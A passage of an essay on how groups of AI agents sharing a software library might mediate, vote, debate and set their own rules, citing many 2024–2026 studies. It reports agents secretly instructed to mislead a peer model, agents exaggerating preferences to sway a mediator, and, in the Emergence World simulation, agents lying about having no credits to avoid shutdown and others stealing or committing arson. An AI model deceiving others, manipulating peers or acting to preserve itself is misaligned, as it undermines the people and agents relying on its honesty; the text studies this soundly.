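(In a tree, proposals branch out from the status quo, like successive refinements of a few basic ideas.)

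Merges fail in a plane because a single agent can block them. Elkind and colleagues give an example with two coalitions of three agents. In each, two members would accept a proposal in the middle, but the third prefers the status quo. A compromise lets the four willing agents leave their coalitions and support the middle proposal together, without the other two.

Their main theorem is that compromises between two coalitions always succeed in a Euclidean space (ordinary space with any number of dimensions) if every point in it is available as a proposal, though the process may be slow. With n agents, the first three kinds of move end after at most n² steps, or 10,000 for the 100 agents in the library example. The proven limit for compromises is nⁿ steps, which for 100 agents is a 1 followed by 200 zeros. Nobody knows whether the process can actually take that long. But there is always a successful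 sequence of at most n² + 1 compromises, so a mediator that chooses its suggestions well could save a great deal of time.

### Why yes-or-no issues are harder

The theorem assumes that there is always another proposal slightly to one side. A set of yes-or-no decisions has no such intermediate points, since the distance between two positions is the number of issues on which they differ.

Suppose the library could adopt any combination of three changes: a faster routine, a stricter check and a compatibility mode. Agent A wants only the faster routine and currently has no coalition partners. Agents B and C have formed a coalition for the stricter check. B wants only that change, while C also wants the faster routine. Agents D and E have formed a coalition for the compatibility mode. D wants only that change, while E also wants the faster routine.

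Agents A, C and E would all support the faster routine on its own, because C and E would rather get one of their two wishes than neither. But any two of the coalitions contain only two of these three agents. Those two agents would form a coalition no larger than the existing pairs, so the rules do not allow the move and the deliberation stops. If all three coalitions take part at once, A, C and E can form a coalition of three.

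With more issues, supporters of the best proposal may be spread over so many coalitions that no two contain enough of them to outnumber an existing coalition. Elkind and colleagues prove that a guarantee for d yes-or-no issues (where d is at least 3) requires compromises among at least d coalitions at once. Three issues require exactly three coalitions, and four require five. For five or more issues, they know only that 2^(d−1) + (d+1)/2 coalitions are always enough. Ten issues therefore require somewhere between 10 and 517 coalitions.

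This is not a serious obstacle in the library, where a mediator can consult all three coalitions, but it would matter in a system with dozens of them. The result also suggests that a mediator should avoid reducing a dispute to yes-or-no questions when it can ask finer ones, such as how often the check should run.

### Compromises written by language models

Elkind and colleagues do not specify where compromise proposals come from. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) uses a language model to write them. Each simulated agent starts alone with an ideal sentence of up to 15 words. Software converts every sentence into a list of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can measure the distance between two texts.

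In each round, the mediator picks two coalitions and computes the average of their positions, weighted by number of members. It asks the language model for ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts and proposes the one closest to the average. The members then vote on whether to move. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority of all agents.

On the library's line, the weighted average for the speed and security coalitions is (55 × 10 + 30 × 4) / 85, or about 7.9. The security agents accept anything below 8, so the proposal narrowly succeeds. With 60 speed agents, the average would be exactly 8 and the security agents would refuse. The stopping rule also fits poorly, because the 55 speed agents could form a majority before the mediator approached anyone else. Briman and colleagues allow a higher threshold but did not use one in their simulations.

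The simulations had 10 to 1,000 agents, each with an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the ideal sentences and the compromises. The best mediator needed 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 for a version that requested one sentence instead of ten and 41.8 for one that proposed random sentences. These averages must come from groups of about ten. Agents start alone and only two coalitions can combine in each round, so a group of 20 would need at least nine rounds to form a majority.

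Some runs had not finished after 10,000 rounds, but only when agents never accepted anything worse than the status quo and a coalition released its members only if enough of them approved the move. With such discipline, however, the final text was closer on average to its supporters' ideals.

I would not put much weight on these results. The simulation assumes that agents prefer whichever text is closer to their ideal, and the mediator picks sentences by closeness, so it is almost guaranteed to do well. A real security agent may care a great deal about a single "not" that barely changes the list of numbers. The mediator also knows every agent's ideal from the start. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* points out that Briman and colleagues give no formal guarantee that agents will stay in the coalitions they join. In that paper's experiments on working teams, no agent wanted to switch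 in 42% to 73% of outcomes, depending on how the researchers prompted the agents.

### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence for AI mediation comes from experiments with people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants in the UK. Members of small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to each other directly.

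Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for a second vote.

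In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with a trained human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, but the human mediators had a real incentive to do well because they were promised a bonus for each winning statement. In further groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time, so the criticisms seem to have helped. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people simply exchanged opinions. Support for the majority's position grew, so part of the convergence may have been minority members giving way.

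In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election with most of the machine's success. Briman and colleagues similarly found that ten drafts work better than one. An AI mediator's advantage may come more from writing many compromises and choosing among them by expected support than from writing a single very good one.

Mediating between AI agents is in one way easier than mediating between people, because agents can rank all 32 drafts themselves. A person won't read that many, so the Habermas Machine has to predict each person's ranking, and its predictions may be less accurate for people who express themselves unusually. But an agent may have orders from its owner that no wording will satisfy, whereas people in an experiment can accept a statement without consequences.

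### Training agents to negotiate

Another approach is to make the agents themselves better at finding compromises. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The copies took opposing personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. In each negotiation, they had up to seven turns to settle one of 1,100 invented dilemmas.

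A separate model judged whether they had reached a concrete agreement. If they had, the model scored from 0 to 5 how much their solution increased people's capacity to understand, act and support one another. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. Training then made the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores more likely.

Agreement rates rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A newer model compared solutions to 100 new conflicts and preferred the trained model's to the original's in 63% of the comparisons where its verdict did not depend on the order of the two answers. A version trained towards the same goal without negotiation won only 42% against the original, so training a model to have good values does not automatically make it good at resolving conflicts.

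The scoring is a concern because it rates any acceptable agreement above no agreement. In one test, a client tells their therapist that they committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and the judge praised this as a realistic synthesis. But this only works if the client agrees to confess, and the dilemma is hard because the client may refuse.

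Anantaprayoon and colleagues accept that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They also did not test which part of the training produced the gains. Every negotiation had two sides, so none included the library's problem, where two coalitions might make a deal that leaves out a third.

### Gemot

Gemot is an open-source tool that offers this kind of mediation to AI agents. According to its developer, agents submit positions and vote on each other's positions on a scale from −2 to +2. The software groups agents with similar voting patterns and identifies the points that divide them. It then writes a compromise designed to win support across the groups and gives it to the agents as a new position in the next round. With the default model, each compromise costs about 30 US cents after a free daily allowance.

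The tool has some sensible safeguards. An agent can formally challenge the analysis and trigger a new one. The software warns users if it extracted no claims from an agent's position, or if opinions converge suspiciously quickly between rounds. It also keeps a signed log that outsiders can check for tampering.

The developer's own tests provide little evidence about the compromises, because none measured whether opposed groups of agents accepted one that they would not have found alone. In one test, Gemot sorted 529 participants in a New Zealand consultation on biodiversity into three groups that mostly matched an earlier analysis. In two games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, agents cited Gemot's briefings in roughly 80% of the steps where they wrote orders. All seven players survived a game with briefings, compared with six in a matching game without them, but the developer notes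 that a single pair of games proves little.

### Agents that hide what they would accept

The theorems of Elkind and colleagues assume that agents are truthful about which proposals they support. On the library's line, the security agents could gain by lying. If they claim that their ideal is 2.5 instead of 4, they appear to accept only proposals below 5. The speed coalition needs some of their votes to reach two-thirds, so the mediator has to lower the proposal from 7 to just under 5, which is much closer to the security agents' true ideal.

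Rankings offer some protection against manipulation. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that adds up how strongly participants feel invites them to exaggerate, while a ranking records only their order of preference. But the paper also expects that some participants could still learn to manipulate a mediator by using it repeatedly. This seems a bigger danger with AI agents, which could practise against a copy of the mediator thousands of times.

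A mediator can also ask for evidence. For example, a security agent that says one check per file is unacceptable should be able to describe an attack that would get past it. Evidence helps the mediator check factual claims, but it can't establish how much an agent cares about compatibility, and checking gets harder if a whole coalition tells the same lie.

### Control over the wording

A mediator has no vote but has considerable power over the result. Every proposal between 0 and 8 wins 85 supporters, so counting supporters does not determine which one the mediator should propose. A proposal at 4 gives the security agents exactly what they want, while one at 7.9 gives them almost nothing. A biased mediator could choose either and truthfully report 85% support.

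The bias could be unintentional. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge which of two statements an agent would prefer, and found that the results shifted considerably depending on which model had written each statement. If the speed coalition and the mediator run on the same model, the mediator might favour that coalition's phrasing.

One remedy is to let the agents draft statements too, rather than only the mediator. On Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents represent people, the agents both write and rank candidate statements. Low and colleagues compared its results with other methods in ten deliberations, using a statement written by a single model as the benchmark. The winning agent-written statements beat the benchmark in 62% of comparisons according to one AI judge and 93% according to another. When a central model wrote the candidates and the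 agents only ranked them, the figures were 24% and 36%. The comparison somewhat favors Habermolt, because its agents had weeks to add statements and the alternatives had a single round. Still, the results don't suggest that agents need a central author to find widely acceptable texts.

As a different remedy, Briman and colleagues suggest letting each coalition run its own copy of the mediator. The speed and security coalitions would then propose competing compromises, and a vote between 4 and 7.9 would at least make the choice visible. Under either remedy, agents need to be able to object to how a draft represents them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the Habermas Machine repeatedly make this demand, arguing that endorsement is not enough if participants cannot trace, contest and reshape how their contributions are used.

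### Support for vague texts

A text can also win support by saying very little. All three library coalitions might endorse "the library should be fast, safe and reliable" and then disagree about what to build. The winning statements on Habermolt had this problem to some extent. On a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), the two judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about how much support they had, putting their win rate against the benchmark at 26% and 87%. Tessler and colleagues expect statements to become blander in larger and more diverse groups.

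Elkind and colleagues' model has a similar weakness. In a Euclidean space, an agent that supports a proposal also supports every smaller step in the same direction. A mediator that only counts supporters can therefore keep shrinking the proposed change without losing any of them. On the library's line, a proposal at 0.1 does as well as one at 7.

For software, the mediator can avoid this problem by proposing working code instead of a statement. Before they vote, the agents can test whether the code runs the check once per file. Decisions about priorities or policy are harder to state so precisely. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement in more specific terms, but the agents would then have to vote again, because they supported the vaguer version.

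A more basic objection is that a mediator should not aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with the participants' freedom to reason for themselves. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by letting a mediator record where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. In the library, the mediator might record that 85 agents accept a faster routine with some form of safety check, and leave how often to run the check to a vote.

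## The case for separate judgement followed by a vote

If a mediator leaves the frequency of the safety check to a vote, the agents may still try to persuade one another before they cast it. Sceptics of discussion would rather prevent this by having each agent study the question alone and lock in a secret vote. Software then opens all the votes together and counts them. The sceptics worry that agents often give way because others disagree, whether or not the opposing argument is good. One agent's error can then spread to the rest, and the final vote counts the same mistake many times.

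### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty.

The effect is large even when individual voters are mediocre. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 voters is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. With 101 voters, about 61 are right on average, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority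 of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that all of this requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes or how. "Does one check per file stop the known attacks?" has such an answer, but "Does speed matter more than compatibility?" may not. If the 55 speed agents vote for the new routine because they value speed, the vote measures how many agents share that priority, and Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to think the larger side is right. The case for separate judgement is therefore strongest for factual questions.

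### Votes that share the same errors

Secret voting stops agents from copying each other's votes, but does not make their errors independent. According to the encyclopedia, voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can mislead them together. If all the library agents rely on the same faulty speed test, they can all be wrong even if they never communicate.

A standard formula estimates how much this matters. If n votes have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

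m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance v, the average of the n correlated votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

With 101 votes and a correlation of 0.3, m is 101/31, or about three. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time, far below 98%. This estimate is rough because the formula matches the variance of the votes, not the exact accuracy of the majority. Adding voters would barely help, since m cannot exceed 1/r, or about 3.3.

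A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

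On two other sets of language questions, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of independent voting. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Mixing models from different developers also helped little, since the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and people disagree about many of the test questions, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings that the models share. But the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

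More realistic versions of the jury theorem allow for shared evidence that is sometimes misleading. In these versions, as a group grows, its reliability approaches but cannot exceed the probability that the evidence points the right way. Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The majority can also outvote agents that have the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks, and the minority was right in roughly a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed. A small classifier trained on the debate logs then predicted when to overrule the majority, and 81% of its reversals were correct. This complicates the sceptics' case, because the classifier relied on a debate that they would have skipped.

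### Why debate may not help on average

Shared errors are a problem with or without discussion, so the case against discussion needs a further argument. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate alone does not make agents more likely to be right.

In their model, each agent has a number of points for every possible answer. It gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of its points. In every round, the agent sees its own previous answer and the others', and adds one point for each answer it sees.

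Suppose five agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. Each agent then adds one point for every answer given, including its own. On average, three of the five first answers will be right, which brings an agent to 6 points against 4, still 60%. If four answers are right, the probability rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out on average, so the expected probability stays at 60% however long the debate lasts. A process with this property is called a martingale.

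In this example, one round of debate lowers the accuracy of the final vote from 68.3% to 66.7%. All five agents see the same answers, so their accuracy rises or falls together and their later votes are correlated.

The proof assumes that each agent sees answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Choi and colleagues extend the result to more varied groups by tracking a measure for the group as a whole. The more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the library, such an agent would give the claim that the new routine is unsafe the same weight whether or not it came with a file that crashes the routine. The theorem does not cover agents that can open the file and test it.

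Choi and colleagues also ran experiments with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
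| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored highest with both models, and longer open debates did worse than short ones. With Qwen, voting's lead over the two-round debate came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points on those six. A larger Qwen model gave nearly the same results with either method. When the agents played different professions, debate beat voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, but lost on school mathematics.

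The accuracy of Qwen's five-round debate rose from about 71% to 83% in an idealised version where any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Some of that gain is luck, because an agent that hits on the right answer by chance also keeps it, but the gain also suggests that agents in an ordinary debate often find the right answer and then abandon it. Applying this rule requires already knowing the answer. A practical substitute, in which agents keep any answer that matched the majority, brought debate almost up to the level of plain voting.

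Defenders of discussion have looked for ways around the theorem. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents report their confidence, and more confident answers get more weight. If those answers are also more likely to be correct, expected accuracy rises from round to round. Combined with more varied starting answers, this method beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that agents can drift towards the right answer if they privately criticise what they read and their criticism favours that answer on balance. Training can strengthen this tendency.

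These conditions are plausible when all the agents want the right answer, but harder to satisfy with rival coalitions, because a speed agent that wants to win has a reason to always report complete confidence.

### Pressure from other agents

In an April 2026 experiment, Ko, Shin and colleagues tested how easily other agents can mislead a language model (*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*). They gave one deciding agent a question and the answers of five peers, each with a short justification. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, and the others answered honestly.

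The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on two kinds of question. The first are hard science and engineering questions with ten options. The second are questions about short stories involving people of different races. The stories do not contain enough information to answer these questions, so the right answer is "unknown". GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

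| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, stories | o4-mini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

GPT-4o scored 46.8% on the science questions when it answered alone. Honest peers raised that score, while a misleading majority lowered it sharply. The reasoning model was no less vulnerable to a misleading majority.

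Longer arguments and stronger models were also more persuasive. When a single misleading peer expanded its case from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points on stories that did contain the answer. When a Qwen2.5-7B agent judged whether a request needed an external tool, its accuracy was 46% against three misleading peers running on the same model, but 28% against three running on the larger version. In a debate between coalitions, the side with longer messages or a better model could therefore gain votes without having better evidence.

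The set-up probably exaggerates the effect. The instructions told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that followed five unanimous peers was partly doing as instructed. The models are also old.

Ko and colleagues did not test majority voting, and it would not have solved this problem. If three of five peers back the same wrong answer, a vote among the five always gives that answer, whereas GPT-4o still got 88% of the stories right. Hidden votes can stop misleading agents from persuading honest ones, but the misleading agents can still vote.

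### Johnson's protocol

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol that protects independent judgement while allowing discussion. It governs a knowledge base that many agents write and check. The library agents might keep such a knowledge base for findings like "one check per file stops the known attacks".

A new contribution goes through several stages:

1. The contribution starts as proposed. If no established agent objects within a set time, such as three hours for a low-stakes topic, it becomes active.
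2. An objection, which must include a reason, sends the contribution to a formal review. The reviewers may discuss it for a limited time, during which nobody can vote.
3. The reviewers then vote for, against or neutral, and choose a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". The result makes the contribution active or retracts it.
4. If the result is unclear, an arbiter examines whether the process was fair and makes a decision. If an agent contests that decision, the case goes to a human.
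5. A trusted agent can later dispute an active contribution, which then goes to new reviewers. A retracted contribution can return with new evidence or a substantial revision.

Every stage has a deadline, and there is a limit on the number of disputes, so a contribution cannot stay unresolved forever.

Nobody may see another agent's vote until voting closes. One way to ensure this is commit-reveal voting. Each agent combines its vote with a secret random number and publishes a fingerprint of the two. Without the random number, other agents could identify the vote by computing the fingerprint of each possible answer. Once all the fingerprints are in, the agents publish their votes and numbers, and anyone can recompute the fingerprints to check that nobody changed their vote. A simpler option is for trusted software to collect the votes and keep them secret until voting closes.

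Votes do not count equally. Each agent has a reputation score

r = α / (α + β)

where α and β both start at 1. Voting with the final decision increases α, and voting against it increases β. If each vote adds one point, an agent that has won eight votes and lost two scores 9/12, or 0.75. Johnson combines this with a second score based on how much other trusted agents trust the agent, and limits how low or high the total weight can go. Newcomers start with the minimum weight.

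Suppose three reviewers, each with a weight of 0.5, vote for a contribution, and two with weights of 0.8 and 0.9 vote against it. The supporters would win an unweighted vote by three to two, but the weighted total is 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.2. Johnson's simulation required a total of at least 0.6 for acceptance and −0.3 or less for rejection. Under those thresholds, this result would be unclear, and the full protocol would send the case to arbitration.

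The protocol also has graduated sanctions for agents that break the rules, starting with warnings, then limits on activity, and finally a ban. The software has to enforce them because some agents do not remember earlier penalties. Agents that merely malfunction go into quarantine first.

### The simulation of 100 agents

Johnson tested parts of the protocol on 100 simulated agents, which were simple scripts rather than language models. In the moderate scenario, 40 were honest. The others included lazy agents that approved everything, malicious agents, broken agents and sycophants that copied the reviewer with the highest reputation. In the stress scenario, 25 were honest. Five agents reviewed each contribution. The table gives precision, the share of accepted contributions that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

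| System | Moderate | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One trusted agent decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |

The protocol beat a simple majority vote in both scenarios, and its lead grew under stress. Commit-reveal was the most useful part. Removing it lowered performance by more than 8 points and made the protocol worse than a simple majority vote.

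The size of that benefit depends on how the simulated agents were scripted. One in ten was a sycophant that copied visible votes, so hiding the votes was bound to help. Ko and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that real agents copy each other too, but the simulation doesn't show how often. The honest agents voted according to the true quality of each contribution, with none of the shared blind spots that Kohli measured, so a panel of real models could do considerably worse.

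The simulation did not test discussion either. The scripts exchanged no arguments, and the simulation simply made an agent's judgement more accurate if it took part in a discussion. Even with this advantage, discussion made no statistically significant difference. The simulation also did not test the sanctions, because no agent broke enough rules to trigger them.

Johnson also applied the voting rules to 1,670 real notes from Community Notes, a programme in which users of X rate corrections to posts. The protocol and a simple majority vote each matched the official result about 99% of the time. The protocol did slightly better than the majority vote on notes with few ratings (99.5% against 98.0%) and worse on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). This suggests that reputation weights help most when there are few voters.

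The weights have a more serious drawback for coalitions, because they reward agreement with the winning side. Suppose the 15 compatibility agents lose ten votes in a row to the speed agents. Each compatibility agent's basic score falls to 1/12 (0.08), while each speed agent's rises to 11/12 (0.92). The minimum weight and the second score would reduce this effect. The protocol also penalises agents that approved something the group later retracts, which gives a minority some credit for being right early. But agents with unpopular priorities could still lose influence over factual questions on which they are reliable.

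### What a vote cannot do

The best reply from defenders of discussion is that a vote cannot combine facts held by different voters. In the library, the case for one check per file depends on one fact from a speed agent and another from a security agent, and they cannot combine these if they vote without talking. In a hidden profile, where the facts that everyone shares are misleading, a larger majority makes the mistake more certain.

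A vote also cannot produce a new option. If one check per file is not on the ballot, it cannot win, however carefully each agent has thought. The agents could write proposals separately before voting, but probably none would propose it without seeing both facts.

The *Jury Theorems* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as the sharing of sources, which makes voters more alike but usually makes each of them more competent. The entry also notes that discussion can spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader too much influence.

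Correlated errors strengthen this reply, because agents that already make similar mistakes have less independence to lose. If 101 agents were independent and each were right 60% of the time, separate voting would be right about 98% of the time, and discussion could lower that considerably by making the agents less independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, separate voting would be right only about 65% of the time. A discussion that raised each agent's accuracy to 70% would then be worthwhile even if the agents all ended up voting the same way.

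The sceptics still have a good case against letting agents see each other's answers too early. Choi and colleagues model agents that react to answers, and Ko and colleagues found that several peers with the same wrong answer can sway an agent that would have been right. Neither result rules out sharing evidence that agents can check for themselves. Before either recommends an option, the speed agent could publish its measurements and the code that produced them, and the security agent could publish the attacks it tested. Any agent could then add one check per file to the ballot as an option, and all 100 agents could run the tests themselves and cast hidden votes.

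## Whether the agents or their owners should make the rules

If agents are to publish their tests before casting hidden votes, someone has to make that order a rule and stop a confident majority from dropping it. One view is that the agents should do this, because they can fix a bad rule within minutes, while an owner may not hear of the problem until the following week and may know little about how the library works.

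The opposing view is that the owners should make the rules, because they answer for any damage their agents do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the usual deterrents, such as dismissal and liability, don't work on agents, so an identifiable party has to answer for each agent's actions. If the new routine exposes the bank's customers to an attack, the bank will be held responsible, not the agents that voted for the routine.

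The two views overlap more than they seem to, because rules exist at several levels. Elinor Ostrom, the scholar of shared resources on whom Kang and Diponegoro drew, distinguished three, which Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies to AI agents:

- Everyday rules govern actions, such as running the safety check once per file.
- Collective-choice rules govern how everyday rules change, such as by a two-thirds vote.
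- Constitutional rules govern how collective-choice rules change, such as who may replace the two-thirds vote with a simple majority.

Agents could write every everyday rule while their owners kept control of the constitutional ones.

### Ostrom's principles in the library

The case for letting agents make their own rules draws on a long record of human self-government. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture (2009), cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always organise and protect such resources better than the people who use them. It also reports experiments in which simply letting participants talk reduced overharvesting, although game theory predicted that talk would make no difference.

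Ostrom found eight principles behind institutions that lasted. The table follows the list in *From Firms to Computation* (2025) and adds what each principle could mean in the library.

| Principle | Meaning for a shared resource | Possible rule in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | A register names the 100 agents that may vote and the files they govern |
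| Fit with local conditions | Rules match local needs | Changes to the file-reading routine need more tests than changes to the manual |
| Collective choice | Those affected by the rules can help change them | All three coalitions vote on any change to the voting rule |
| Monitoring | Monitors answer to the users | Each coalition can inspect the work of the agents that check the log |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the offence | Skipping a test brings a warning, and repeated skipping costs an agent its right to submit code |
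| Conflict resolution | Disputes have a quick, cheap remedy | A panel with one agent from each coalition rules within an hour |
| Right to self-govern | Outside authorities respect the users' rules | Owners do not overrule a valid vote whenever they dislike it |
| Nested layers | Small units govern themselves within larger ones | Agents working on one module settle its details, and all 100 decide what affects the whole library |

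Software can apply such rules directly. In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis formalised Ostrom's principles for computer systems that share scarce resources (*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*). They cared more about keeping the distribution mechanism going when some participants make mistakes or break the rules than about finding the best possible distribution.

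The comparison with a fishery is loose, because code does not run out when another agent uses it, though reviewing time and test machines do. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same comparison for the memory that agents share. Shared memory is information, not a physical resource like fish or timber, but it still needs boundaries, monitoring and a way to correct errors. The paper's design leaves conflicts to human judgement or to an explicit governance process.

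A bigger difference is who bears the consequences. A fisher who helps write a bad rule catches fewer fish the next year, but a library agent that does so loses nothing, while its owner and the people whose programs depend on the library may lose a lot. Read strictly, the principle of collective choice therefore gives the say over the rules to those people, not to the agents. An agent's vote can still serve its owner's interests, as supporters of self-government can argue, but only if the agent represents its owner faithfully. People who use the library without having an agent there get no vote.

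### Emergence World

Simulated societies show something of what agents do when they can make rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) built a town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools, and ran five copies of it for 15 days each. Every copy had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and only the underlying model differed. Agents had to maintain their energy to stay alive, and they could steal, punch one another and burn down buildings.

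Any agent at the town hall could draft a proposal, which passed if 70% of the votes were in favour. A successful proposal could add a rule, move resources or punish an agent. Every town started with the same constitution, which prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, so the experiment tested whether agents would follow and extend a constitution that people had written.

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Voting | New articles | Crime |
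|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55% to 85% in favour | 12 | Extreme |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Most votes of all, close to 55% in favour | 15 | Medium |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | A few proposals | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 | Low |

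The Claude town is the best evidence for self-government, but it has two weaknesses. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, although they accept that the high number of votes suggests active participation. The agents also broke the ban on deception. In 18 cases that the researchers confirmed from the credit records, a Claude agent that still had credits told others it had none left and needed one to avoid shutting down. No other town had as many confirmed cases.

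The mixed town is more like the library, where agents with different outlooks have to agree. Its agents voted more than those in any other town, but approval was well below the 70% that a proposal needed. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. The 15 new articles the town wrote were not enough to protect its ten agents, seven of whom died.

These results come from one representative run per town, and the models were mostly cheap versions. The towns also had almost no enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) says that an agent could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect. The Grok town's collapse is therefore weak evidence about agents that can enforce their rules.

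### Laws that the software carries out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round. They could propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested each law and showed the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved the law, the software applied it in every later round.

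Rehm ran the game 40 times in each condition, using eight models. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of games without laws and 75.0% of games with them. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually yield only 28 units per round, while five agents needed 35. The success rate there was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

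The agents often proposed surviving the shortage by removing a member, which would have left enough fish for the rest. But when the preview named the member to be removed, only 1.6% of these laws passed. Rehm then replayed votes on one such law. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has a lot of influence over which laws the agents pass, even if the agents write all the laws.

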